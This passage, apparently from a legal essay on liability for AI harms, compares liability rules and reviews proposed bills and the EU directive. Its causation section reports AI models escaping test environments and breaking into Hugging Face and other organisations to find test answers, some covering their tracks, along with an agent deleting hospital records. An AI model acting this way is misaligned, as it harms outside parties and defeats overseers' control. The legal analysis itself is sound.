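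Ramakrishnan expects common usage to become a bigger obstacle to strict liability as dangerous capabilities spread. He quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who predicted in April 2026 that open models from China would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half. It would be perverse if developers escaped strict liability because more of them created the same danger. A legislature can avoid this by leaving common usage out of the statute.

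### The case for negligence with a malfunction rule

Even without the common-usage problem, Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could say which models are abnormally dangerous. A model that can design a new pathogen plausibly qualifies, unlike one that can send emails efficiently. But he asks how a court should classify a model that can find vulnerabilities in sophisticated code, or one that can find them only in simple code. The real difference between these abilities is how much harm they are likely to cause and how good a reason the developer needs for releasing them. A court that sorts models on this basis is already doing a negligence analysis, but less openly.

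This is more of a problem for judges who have to draw the line case by case than for a legislature, which can pick a somewhat arbitrary threshold and announce it beforehand.

Courts have also generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous items strictly liable for what buyers do with them. In 1985 an Oregon court refused to hold a gun manufacturer strictly liable, reasoning that the danger must come from the activity itself and not from misuse. The test in the Restatement (Third) is the risk that remains when *everyone* takes care, so the risk of criminal misuse doesn't count. Both points count against strict liability for releasing a model that someone else misuses, but they don't help a developer whose model escapes during internal use.

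Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree most sharply about whether a court can find a developer negligent for deciding to release a model at all. In a July 2026 paper that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil argues that some failures come from behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent. In those cases, a court could not name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, so the victim's negligence claim would fail.

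Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. He also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead say that they tested the model properly. He thinks a developer that told a jury it had released a dangerous model with no way to reduce the danger would risk punitive damages.

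This answer is convincing when the developer knew its model was dangerous, but less so when the model passed every reasonable test and then failed in a way nobody had thought of, because a jury could well decide that releasing it was sensible at the time. Under the American tests, if reasonable care includes keeping a model off the market, then care can always remove the risk of release, and no release would ever be abnormally dangerous. Weil's position requires courts to treat the decision to release as the activity and to ask what risk remains once the developer has decided to release.

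Ramakrishnan relies on his malfunction rule, the AI version of res ipsa loquitur, for victims who would struggle to prove carelessness. He suggests two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. The first is behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, such as fraud. The second is behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation of users or third parties.

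A chatbot would count as malfunctioning if it encouraged a suicidal user to kill himself, or told a psychotic user he was right to think his mother was plotting to murder him. A medical chatbot would not count as malfunctioning if it suggested a plausible diagnosis that turned out to be wrong. The agent that deleted a hospital's records would probably fall under the second definition, because no hospital that asks an agent to free up space expects it to delete records.

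Ramakrishnan points out that many of the people best qualified to testify against a developer used to work for one, may still own its shares, or need its permission to study its models. Under the malfunction rule, a victim could get to a jury without finding such a witness.

But the developer could still win by showing that it took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan also discusses a stronger version, in which the developer has to prove that it was careful, but if it succeeds, the victim still gets nothing, whereas absolute liability would compensate her. In practice, the difference may be small when the AI's behaviour is shocking, since a jury that has read a chatbot's encouragement of suicide is unlikely to be persuaded by the developer's test results. The difference is much larger for an accident that looks like bad luck. Ramakrishnan is open to strict product liability for a narrow class of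 egregious malfunctions, so he mainly objects to a strict rule that covers much more.

### Logue's three conditions

Logue gets to no-fault liability without asking whether AI is abnormally dangerous. He would impose enterprise liability wherever three conditions hold:

- The AI business can reduce the risk more cheaply than anyone else who would respond to liability.
- Consumers will not protect themselves, however the law treats them.
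- The remaining risk is insurable, because accidents happen to different people at different times.

The condition about consumers rests partly on their poor judgement of risk and partly on the fact that health and disability insurers do not charge people more for using a risky AI product. Insured people therefore have no financial reason to avoid such a product or to demand a safer one.

Logue thinks all three conditions hold for physical injuries from self-driving cars, medical AI and robots. He would make manufacturers and deployers pay for those injuries under a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation, with fixed benefits and administrative decisions in place of lawsuits. Victims would get payment more easily but would give up their tort claims under state law.

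Financial advice fails the insurance condition because market losses hit many customers at once. Enterprise liability would make the adviser guarantee customers against those losses. Logue would still hold the adviser liable for negligent advice and disloyalty, and strictly liable for errors in carrying out instructions. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) likewise favour different rules for different uses of AI and types of harm.

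A catastrophe fits this scheme poorly because it would cause physical injury, but its losses would be highly correlated, like those of a market crash. Suppose attackers use a frontier model to shut down a region's electricity in winter, and people die of cold. The developer may well be the party best able to reduce the risk, although the attackers' involvement makes this less certain than it is for a faulty car. The victims are even less able to protect themselves than Logue's consumers, since they may never have bought or used the model. But the deaths would all come at once from the same cause, so the losses could exceed what any insurer would cover.

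Taken literally, Logue's conditions count against enterprise liability in the case that most worries its supporters. But the comparison with financial advice is limited, because an adviser cannot make the market safer, whereas a developer can test a model for longer, restrict access to it or decide not to release it. The failure of the insurance condition is a good reason to doubt that liability would compensate all the victims, but a weaker reason to exempt the developer from liability.

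Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, makes an objection that applies even to ordinary injuries. Strict enterprise liability would make businesses buy insurance for many injuries that people already insure themselves against. If the added safety is worth less than the added cost of insurance, the people the rule is meant to protect end up worse off. This seems right for a patient who already has good health insurance, but it is less of a concern for an uninsured bystander.

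### A chemical plant and a frontier model

India's rule grew out of a leak from a chemical plant, and a model differs from such a plant in ways that affect how well the rule fits. A plant stays in one place, so its owner knows who lives nearby, and the authorities can keep housing away from it or plan an evacuation. A model has no comparable group of neighbours, because people anywhere can use it and it can injure people in countries where its developer has never done business.

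A chemical company can measure how poisonous a gas is and how it behaves when it leaks, whereas an AI developer may learn what a model can do only after training it, and users may find abilities that the developer missed. This weakens one argument for absolute liability, because Bhagwati justified the rule partly by the company's superior knowledge of its hazards. But an AI developer still knows far more about its model than anyone else does, and a rule that excused developers for not knowing about a hazard would reward those that did little testing.

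A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can withdraw it after release, whereas a plant owner cannot recover leaked gas. The developer therefore has more control and, arguably, a stronger duty to use it. A developer that publishes the weights has no more control over the copies than Union Carbide had over the gas that leaked at Bhopal, but it released the weights deliberately.

The most important difference between frontier AI and a chemical plant is the part that other people play in the harm. Gas poisons whoever breathes it without anyone choosing to use it, whereas most harm from a released model involves a user's request or a deployer's decision, and sometimes a crime. The comparison therefore works best for models that a company uses internally. In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of a model it was keeping to itself when the model got out of its test environment, and the damage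 fell on an outsider who had nothing to do with it. This closely resembles what happened at Shriram's plant in Delhi, and the Indian rule needs the least adaptation for accidents of this kind.

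## What the proposed laws say

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill that any American state could adopt, declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is an abnormally dangerous activity. A judge applying it wouldn't have to decide that difficult question by weighing the six factors of the Restatement or asking whether AI is in common usage.

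The sentence doesn't mention internal use. If a finished model escaped while staff were using it for research, the developer could argue that it was not developing or releasing the model at the time. This argument looks weak because the next clause makes the developer liable for all catastrophic harm its model causes, but adding two words to the bill would rule it out.

### Which harms count

The bill covers only catastrophic harm, which has to reach at least one of four thresholds:

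- 100 deaths
- substantial physical injury or illness to 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of damage to property

The hospital whose records an AI agent deleted would get nothing under this bill, because one allergic reaction and a two-day shutdown fall far below its numerical thresholds. The infrastructure threshold uses a federal definition and also covers anything whose disruption would have a debilitating impact on the state's security, economy, health or safety. A failure at a single hospital would rarely qualify, but the same failure at every hospital in the state probably would.

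Any threshold treats similar victims differently. If a model kills 99 people, their families have to prove negligence or a defect, but if it kills 100, all the families can recover without proving either. The bill also lets "any person suffering catastrophic harm" sue, although no single person suffers 100 deaths. A court would presumably let each family claim for its own loss, but each might first have to show that the model had killed 99 other people.

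Deaths and injuries can come from one event or add up over any 12 months across all of a developer's models, which makes the bill much broader than its title suggests. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could contribute to 100 suicides in a year without any single event that people would call a catastrophe. If courts accepted that the chatbot caused those deaths, its developer would be strictly liable for them. The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), argues for the bill mainly by citing disasters such as a bioweapon attack.

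The bill also does not list which losses are recoverable. If an AI-assisted attack shuts down the power grid, it is unclear whether a shop can claim its lost income, which negligence law usually does not compensate.

### Which companies pay

The bill defines a frontier developer as a company that has carried out a training run of more than 10^26 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) and that develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The figure is in square brackets, so each state can choose its own.

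According to the institute's summary, the bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the bill applies this threshold to the company. A company that has crossed it once is therefore also liable for its smaller models if they are capable of catastrophic harm, while a company that has never crossed it is not covered, even if it builds an equally dangerous model. The threshold is easy to apply because a developer knows roughly how much computation it plans to use, but it will miss a growing number of dangerous models as training becomes more efficient.

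To count as a frontier model, a model must be able to perform tasks in at least two domains of human thought, such as language and planning, and to cause harm on the scale of the four thresholds. A developer may struggle to judge the second condition before release, but after a disaster, victims can cite the harm as evidence that the model met it.

The definition of a developer includes parent companies and affiliates with day-to-day managerial authority over developing, training, evaluating or releasing models. Passive investors and lenders are exempt. Covering parent companies partly addresses the problem of a subsidiary that has too little money to pay. But a parent could still protect its assets by funding the subsidiary and leaving daily decisions to the subsidiary's managers.

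A model often has more than one developer. The bill makes all the frontier developers in the "chain of development" jointly and severally liable, and lets one that pays recover from the others according to how much each contributed to the harm. The chain includes the developer of the base model, any developer that substantially fine-tuned it, and any that released its weights. It excludes anyone whose part was too remote to be a proximate cause, meaning a cause close enough to the harm to carry legal liability.

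The chain also includes the developer of a model that was distilled, meaning that someone trained a new model on its outputs. A rival can distil a model without permission, so the bill, read literally, could make a developer pay for a disaster caused by an unauthorised imitation, unless the developer persuaded the court that its contribution was too remote.

### Five years for open weights

A developer that releases a model's weights is liable for "all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm" from any use of the model, or of any model derived from it, within five years of the release. New models replace old ones so quickly that five years would probably cover most of a model's useful life. The limit means the developer is not liable under this rule for later uses of copies that it cannot recall.

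Oddly, this rule seems more lenient than the one for models that stay on a developer's servers, which has no time limit and doesn't mention foreseeability. A developer that publishes a dangerous model and gives up all control of it could argue that it owes less than one that kept control. Victims could reply that the general rule also covers open-weight models, but then the five-year rule would have no purpose. The drafters should clarify whether the general rule applies to open-weight models.

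The bill also has a mistake in its wording that should be corrected. Its open-weight rule and most of its exemptions refer to a "high-capability AI model", a term it never defines. The numbered definitions skip from three to five, so one may have dropped out of an earlier draft.

### The exemption for deployers

The bill exempts everyone downstream from the liability it creates, unless they belong to the developer's corporate group or are themselves frontier developers in the chain. Those exempt include deployers, resellers, cloud providers, end users, universities, and suppliers of datasets and software tools. They remain liable under other laws, so a victim could still sue a careless deployer for negligence. The exemption is narrower than the channelling of liability in nuclear law, which exempts everyone except the plant operator.

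The Future of Life Institute wants to stop developers from using contracts to pass their liability to smaller firms, which can do little to test or repair the underlying model. The bill voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to cover what a frontier developer has to pay under the bill. It also overrides terms of service that force victims into arbitration or limit what they can claim, although the Federal Arbitration Act might override the ban on forced arbitration.

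This protection is reasonable for a start-up that has to accept whatever terms a developer offers. It is harder to justify for a large bank that asks for a model with fewer safeguards and agrees to bear the risk in return. The developer couldn't enforce that agreement under the bill, so it would have to charge for the risk or refuse the request. The institute might well prefer that it refuse.

A more serious problem with the ban on indemnity contracts is that, read literally, it would void the developer's liability insurance. A liability policy is a contract in which an insurer, who is not a frontier developer, agrees to indemnify and defend the policyholder. A court would probably avoid the literal reading, because it would leave victims with less money to claim. But an insurer facing a claim for billions would have a strong incentive to argue for it. The drafters could prevent that argument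 by exempting insurance.

### How close the bill comes to absolute liability

The link printed on the bill uses the term "absolute liability", but the text refers only to strict liability, which is more accurate. The bill clearly has the first of the four features of absolute enterprise liability, since victims don't have to prove fault, and largely has the third, since the business that builds the model pays.

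The bill only partly has the second feature, the removal of the traditional defences. It bars a developer from arguing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly, or had intentions of its own. It doesn't mention acts of God or strangers, consent, or the victim's own fault. Because the bill places frontier AI within the common law on abnormally dangerous activities, a court would probably apply that law's existing defences. Under the Restatement (Second), a third party's carelessness or a force of nature doesn't excuse the defendant, but the victim's knowing acceptance of the risk usually does.

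The Restatement's rule on third parties covers innocent, negligent and reckless acts but does not mention deliberate ones. In the institute's own example of a bioweapon, the developer would therefore argue that the terrorist was the proximate cause of the deaths, and the bill does not rule this out. The victims could cite one of the bill's opening findings, which attributes every catastrophic harm by a model to the people who designed, trained and released it, but a finding has less legal force than a rule. An Indian-style statute would state that a third party's crime is no defence.

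The bill lacks the fourth feature, damages scaled to the size of the enterprise. It also doesn't cap damages or require developers to carry insurance. It does let the state's attorney general seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit when the harm involves critical infrastructure. A court could conceivably use the unlimited penalties to impose an amount that matters to a very large company. But it is unclear what counts as a violation. The bill makes developers pay for harm but doesn't prohibit any conduct, so a developer that took every precaution could face a penalty without having broken a rule.

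### A second bill for ordinary accidents

The hospital would do better under the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a companion model bill. It declares frontier models to be products and their developers to be manufacturers, which settles whether software counts as a product. It covers a general-purpose model that could cause a single death or a serious injury when operating without meaningful human control, instead of setting a threshold of 100 deaths.

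In return, the victim has to prove a defect. The bill directs courts to consider whether a person could realistically have understood and stopped what the model was doing, whether the developer had reasonable security and safeguards, and how well it tested the model before release. For the agent that deleted the hospital's records, the first factor would matter most. An approval step before each deletion would have prevented the accident, but a stop button would not help much if the agent could delete everything before anyone reached it.

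These factors make the defect test look a lot like negligence, as critics of product liability for AI might expect. The bill's evidence rules help victims more. Developers must keep test results, incident reports and logs of the model's behaviour for at least six years after release, and if relevant records are missing, the court may assume they would have counted against the developer.

The two bills treat deployers in opposite ways. Under the product bill, the software company that sold the agent to the hospital is jointly and severally liable with the developer, to the extent that its own conduct was a proximate cause. If someone else altered the model in a way the developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen, and the alteration caused the harm, that person becomes the manufacturer. The developer has to prove this, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't count as such an alteration. The product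 bill's ban on indemnity contracts is better worded, because it applies only to parties in the value chain and so doesn't cover insurers.

### The bills in Congress

Federal proposals range from product liability to liability without fault. The oldest is the AI LEAD Act, *S. 2937* (2025), which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the bill covers any AI system, from a frontier model to a simple prediction tool. It would let victims sue developers over defective design, failure to warn, a broken express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous product. One part of a much larger draft bill on AI includes similar grounds for suing developers, according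 to a summary from Senator Blackburn's office.

The AI LEAD Act would let a victim sue the deployer as if it were the developer when the developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts. The deployer could then try to recover the money from the developer, though it may recover little from a bankrupt or absent company. If the developer is solvent and in court, a deployer that did nothing wrong would drop out of the case. Foreign developers would also have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers.

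This protects victims better than the institute's catastrophe bill does, and gives deployers a reason to avoid suppliers with no money. But a small deployer may have no money either. A hospital might also be unable to sue, because the summary lists only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general as claimants, even though the section on developers refers to harm to businesses as well as consumers.

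The bill applies to any lawsuit filed after it becomes law, even if the harm happened earlier. That helps people who have already been harmed, but it cannot change what precautions developers took before the harm. The bill overrides state law only where the two conflict and allows stronger state protections, so a state could plausibly adopt the institute's catastrophe bill as well.

Two newer proposals are about AI agents. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, the day after a Senate hearing on agents that hack into other people's systems. One of the incidents before the hearing involved about 1,200 OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment, tried to steal data and covered their tracks. The Taiwanese reporter 葉 (2026) writes in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act,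 the main federal law against hacking, which generally requires proof of intent.

The amendment makes a developer criminally and civilly liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable measures against hacking. An operator is liable if it knows that its agent will recklessly cause damage by hacking. Before the announcement, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that the bill would target "reckless design", which would be much harder to prove than a failure to take reasonable measures.

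The Hawley–Murphy bill demands less of developers than strict liability does, but its punishments are much harsher. A careful developer would owe nothing, however much damage its agent did. Murphy said that executives could go to prison. Requiring some fault is easier to defend in a law that can imprison people than in one that only makes companies pay.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft goes further on civil liability. She released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act as a discussion draft on 7 October, according to Targeted News Service. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that it would hold developers responsible for harm by their agents even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026) adds in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. This would help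 a company if a stranger's agent broke into its database. Of the federal proposals, the CLAIM Act is the closest to the Indian rule, although removing the need to prove fault doesn't by itself remove the other defences.

### The European directive

The European Union already has a law that will bind developers, the revised Product Liability Directive. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026 to products that reach the market after that date. The directive makes the manufacturer of defective software liable without proof of fault. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can usually claim from the importer or the manufacturer's representative instead.

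The directive compensates only human beings. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and any data used for those purposes. If the hospital were in Europe, the allergic patient could claim under the directive, but the hospital would have to rely on its contract or on national negligence law.

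Developers also keep several defences. The most important one for AI excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence might excuse the same unpredictable failures on which Weil bases his case for strict liability. A member state may remove the defence for particular types of product when the public interest justifies it, so a government that wanted stricter liability for frontier AI could start by removing it for those models. The defence becomes harder to use if the developer continues to update a model, because the relevant knowledge includes what people learn while the model is still under the developer's control.

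The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. The institute's catastrophe bill has no such exemption for open-weight models.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have kept the requirement of fault but made claims easier to prove by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Victims who cannot use the product directive therefore still depend on each member state's negligence law. The EU has begun to enforce its AI Act, which Axios notes lets regulators fine companies that break certain disclosure rules, but these fines do not compensate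 victims.

The table compares the main proposals with the European directive.

| Law | Trigger | Defendant | Standard | Defences | Remedy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill | Catastrophic harm | Frontier developers | No fault or defect needed | Model's autonomy barred, others not mentioned | Damages and civil penalties | Model bill, July 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Harm by an AI agent | Developer | No fault needed | Reasonable care is no defence | Lawsuits by third parties | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
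| Hawley–Murphy bill | Hacking by an AI agent | Developer and operator | Lack of reasonable safeguards (developer), knowledge (operator) | Developer had reasonable safeguards | Criminal and civil liability | Announced October 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Harm by any AI system | Developer, sometimes deployer | Defect, failure to warn, broken warranty or unreasonable danger | Contracts cannot waive liability | Lawsuits by individuals and attorneys general | Introduced September 2025 |
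| EU Product Liability Directive | Injury, or damage to private property or data | Manufacturer, importer and some others | Defect | Undiscoverable defect, among others | Compensation for individuals | Applies from 9 December 2026 |

### A shield in Illinois

Some states are considering bills that would reduce developers' liability. Illinois SB 3444, which OpenAI supports, would shield a developer from liability for harm it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it publishes safety documents. Recklessness means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, which is much harder to prove than carelessness.

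A developer that skipped a test its competitors run could lose a negligence case today. Under the Illinois bill, that developer would win unless the victim could show it knew how dangerous the omission was. Besides ruling out strict liability, the bill would therefore leave victims with weaker claims than they have under existing law. It could also discourage developers from investigating risks, because recklessness is harder to prove against a company that never looked.

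The best argument for such a shield is that it encourages developers to publish their safety plans and lets them release useful models without fear of unpredictable damages. But a company can publish a poor plan. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes other state bills that protect companies which follow recognised risk-management practices, such as the framework of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. This is a better condition because the company must act on the risk as well as write about it. MultiState also reports bills in Illinois and New York that would treat AI as a product, so the same legislature has been considering opposing proposals.

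### The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules

The Trump administration has made liability its main answer to concerns about AI safety. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

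Taken at face value, Bessent's statement describes strict liability, but existing American law mostly requires proof of carelessness or a defect. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that the law is unsettled on whether developers must keep their models from contributing to harm, or whether users bear some of the responsibility. The Justice Department would also have trouble because the hacking law requires intent. Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

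The administration has nevertheless begun to make its own demands. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing, a new White House task force declared that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. It also threatened unspecified consequences. At the Senate hearing nine days earlier, the law professor Paul Ohm had testified that no current law requires AI companies to report when someone hacks or exploits their most advanced models.

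Ohm thinks existing tort law is flexible enough to cover many AI cases, but Roll Call reports that he still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Hawley, who chaired the hearing, also wants new legislation, unlike most of his party. Several Republicans on his subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China. An administration that wants creators to be liable for what they build could consistently support Trahan's draft, but it would have to accept a new law.

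## Proving causation from the developer to the victim

Under absolute liability, a victim does not have to prove fault, but she still has to prove that the developer's model caused her loss. She has to show both factual causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the model, and proximate causation, meaning that the link between the model and the harm is close enough. Civil courts usually require causation to be more likely than not, so a victim who can show only a 49 per cent chance recovers nothing.

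Removing fault also makes factual causation easier to prove. In a negligence case, the hospital whose records an AI agent deleted would have to show that the precaution the developer failed to take would have saved the records. If the developer skipped a safety test, it could argue that the test would have missed the problem anyway. Under a no-fault rule, the hospital would only have to show that the records would not have been deleted if the developer had never supplied the model.

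Proximate causation limits how far this comparison extends. A burglar's parents are a factual cause of his burglaries, but no court would make them pay. In strict liability cases, American courts also require the harm to come from the danger that makes the activity abnormal. If a lorry full of dynamite runs over a pedestrian, strict liability for explosives doesn't apply, because the dynamite didn't cause the injury.

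Absolute liability makes proximate cause harder to apply, because the old exception for the act of a stranger was partly a rule about causation. Even after a legislature abolishes the exception, a developer can still argue that the stranger's act was the proximate cause of the harm.

### When the developer runs the model itself

Causation is easiest to prove when a developer's own agents do the damage. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agent reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but there was no sign of tampering with the public models. The company had hired forensic specialists and had a log of more than 17,000 events, but it still did not know which model the agent used.

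Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that it had been testing the hacking abilities of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, with their safeguards reduced. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. They also entered four accounts on other online services, two of which they used in the operation. *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) covers the fuller report that OpenAI released in August.

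Hugging Face could have proved causation without much trouble once OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that the intruding models were its own. Without that disclosure, it would have been difficult to prove whose models they were. No customer or criminal intervened between OpenAI and the damage. Hugging Face's systems had weaknesses, which it has since fixed, but the intrusion would not have happened without OpenAI's models.

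Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to sue OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). He asked OpenAI to publish the records of what its agents did and to provide $100 million of computing power for Hugging Face's users to build cyber defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026).

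A court would award Hugging Face only the losses it could prove, such as forensic fees and staff time. Those may be far smaller than the $100 million, which was not an estimate of the company's losses. They are also mostly financial, and negligence law often doesn't compensate financial losses. Ramakrishnan wants courts to make an exception when a model causes financial loss by acting much as a serious human wrongdoer would, and breaking into a company's database is a clear example.

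In September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group that OpenAI's models had not hacked, sued OpenAI in California under the state's unfair competition law. The group wants a court order against further intrusions and says that responding to the incident diverted its work and resources (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). In an ordinary tort claim, that harm would be remote because the group chose to respond. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Even if granted, the order would not compensate Hugging Face.

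OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, in one case as early as April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the test environment.

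In the most serious incident, a model took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, software that a model had put online ran on 15 outside computers, and the model obtained the credentials of a security company it had no prior information about. Anthropic contacted the organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had noticed nothing. Anthropic's account mentions no payment to any of them. Anthropic later counted a fourth incident in tests built by the same partner.

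The security company could probably still prove proximate causation, because unauthorised access to strangers' computers is exactly what makes a hacking test dangerous, even though nobody could have predicted that this particular company would suffer. Under a no-fault rule, the victims also wouldn't need to find out whether Anthropic or Irregular made the mistake about internet access. Anthropic wrote that it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, but that statement is not an offer to pay the victims.

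The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July 2026, according to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026). eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's *Incident Report* describes them as directed at real people and organisations. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, so nobody has a claim for damages under any of the rules.

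If one of the attempts had succeeded, the developers could have blamed the institute. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute's researchers deliberately gave the models internet access and turned off safety filters. Under a strictly worded absolute rule, this argument would not have helped Anthropic or OpenAI, because the harm would not have happened without their models. But the institute ran the test, which puts it closer to a deployer than to a developer.

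### When a deployer's agent causes the damage

Deployers usually make causation harder to prove, because they add their own software and instructions. Eastland reports few precedents on who pays when an agent goes wrong. The agent at the hospital would not have deleted the records if any one of the base model, the software company's program or the administrator's instruction had been missing. All three are factual causes, and a victim doesn't have to show that the model was the only one.

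She does have to show that the model made a difference. If an ordinary bug in the software company's program had wiped the records folder regardless of what the model did, the developer would owe nothing, even under an absolute rule.

The case would be much less clear if the bug had instead caused the program to mislabel the records as temporary files, and the model had relied on the label and deleted them. The model would be a factual cause because it deleted the records. But a careful human assistant could easily have made the same mistake, and a wrong label has little to do with what makes frontier AI dangerous. A court that requires the harm to come from the special danger of the activity might therefore not hold the developer liable, though the developer would probably be liable under a statute that covers all harm caused by a model.

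An expert could investigate by repeating the task with different parts of the agent replaced or removed. Suppose the original agent deletes the records in 40 of 1,000 runs. With a rival's base model, it deletes them in none, and with the original model minus the extra training another firm gave it, it deletes them in 38. These results would suggest that the base model caused the deletions. If the agent deleted the records just as often with the rival's model, the results would suggest that the software company's program was the cause.

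The test needs many repetitions because a model can give different responses to the same instruction. It also needs the exact version of the model that the hospital used, which the developer may have retired before the trial. The hospital cannot preserve a model that runs on someone else's servers, so a court would have to order the developer to keep it.

Joint and several liability spares the hospital most of this work, because the hospital only has to show that the base model was one of the causes. The companies can argue about their shares afterwards, which is sensible because they have the technical evidence and can afford the experts.

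### When a user misuses the model

When someone deliberately misuses a model, that person's choice comes between the model and the harm. Courts have often treated a deliberate crime as breaking the causal link, but they make exceptions when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct dangerous. A developer that tests whether its models can help someone make biological weapons would struggle to argue later that a biological attack was unforeseeable.

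Factual causation alone would cover many more cases than this. In Ramakrishnan's example of a model that teaches a novice to program, the novice might never have been able to rob a crypto wallet without the lessons. In his other example, the university carelessly fine-tuned a sound model into a bad diagnostic tool, which would not exist without that model. If factual causation were enough for liability, the developers of both models would have to pay.

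A high harm threshold would exclude such cases, as supporters of strict liability can point out, but only when the harm is small. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill would not cover one robbed wallet, because its threshold is 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. But a threshold measures the size of the harm, not how close the developer was to it. If the former student stole $2 billion from an exchange, the harm would pass the threshold, although the programming lessons were the same. If hundreds of hospitals adopted the university's tool and it killed 100 patients, the bill would exempt the careless university but might not exempt the developer of the sound model.

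A material-contribution test is a better way to narrow the rule. The developer would pay only if the model contributed substantially to the harm. English courts have used the phrase "material contribution" since a 1956 case about a worker who fell ill from industrial dust, in which any more than trivial contribution counted as material. That test helped the worker, who could not prove which dust had made him ill. The test for AI would have to be stricter, because it is meant to excuse developers whose models provided only general skills.

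A court could compare what the criminal could do with the model to what he could have done with only textbooks, search engines and human advisers. Let *p₀* be his chance of success without the model and *p₁* his chance with it. If the model never makes success less likely, and he did succeed, the probability that he would have failed without it is (*p₁* − *p₀*) / *p₁*.

To meet the usual standard of proof, the victim must show that the model more than doubled the attacker's chance of success. Suppose the model raised that chance from 10 to 15 per cent. The probability that the attack would have failed without the model is then 5/15, or about 33 per cent, so the victim loses. If the model raised the chance from 2 to 10 per cent, the probability is 8/10, or 80 per cent, and the victim wins.

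Researchers can estimate such numbers by giving volunteers a harmless task of similar difficulty and letting half use the model and half use only the internet. The results are averages, but a court has to judge one person. A trained biologist may gain little from a model that would greatly help a beginner, or he may be the only one who knows enough to use its advice. The comparison should also cover the scale of the harm. If an attacker could have shut down one hospital by himself but shut down 50 with the model's help, the model caused the other 49 shutdowns.

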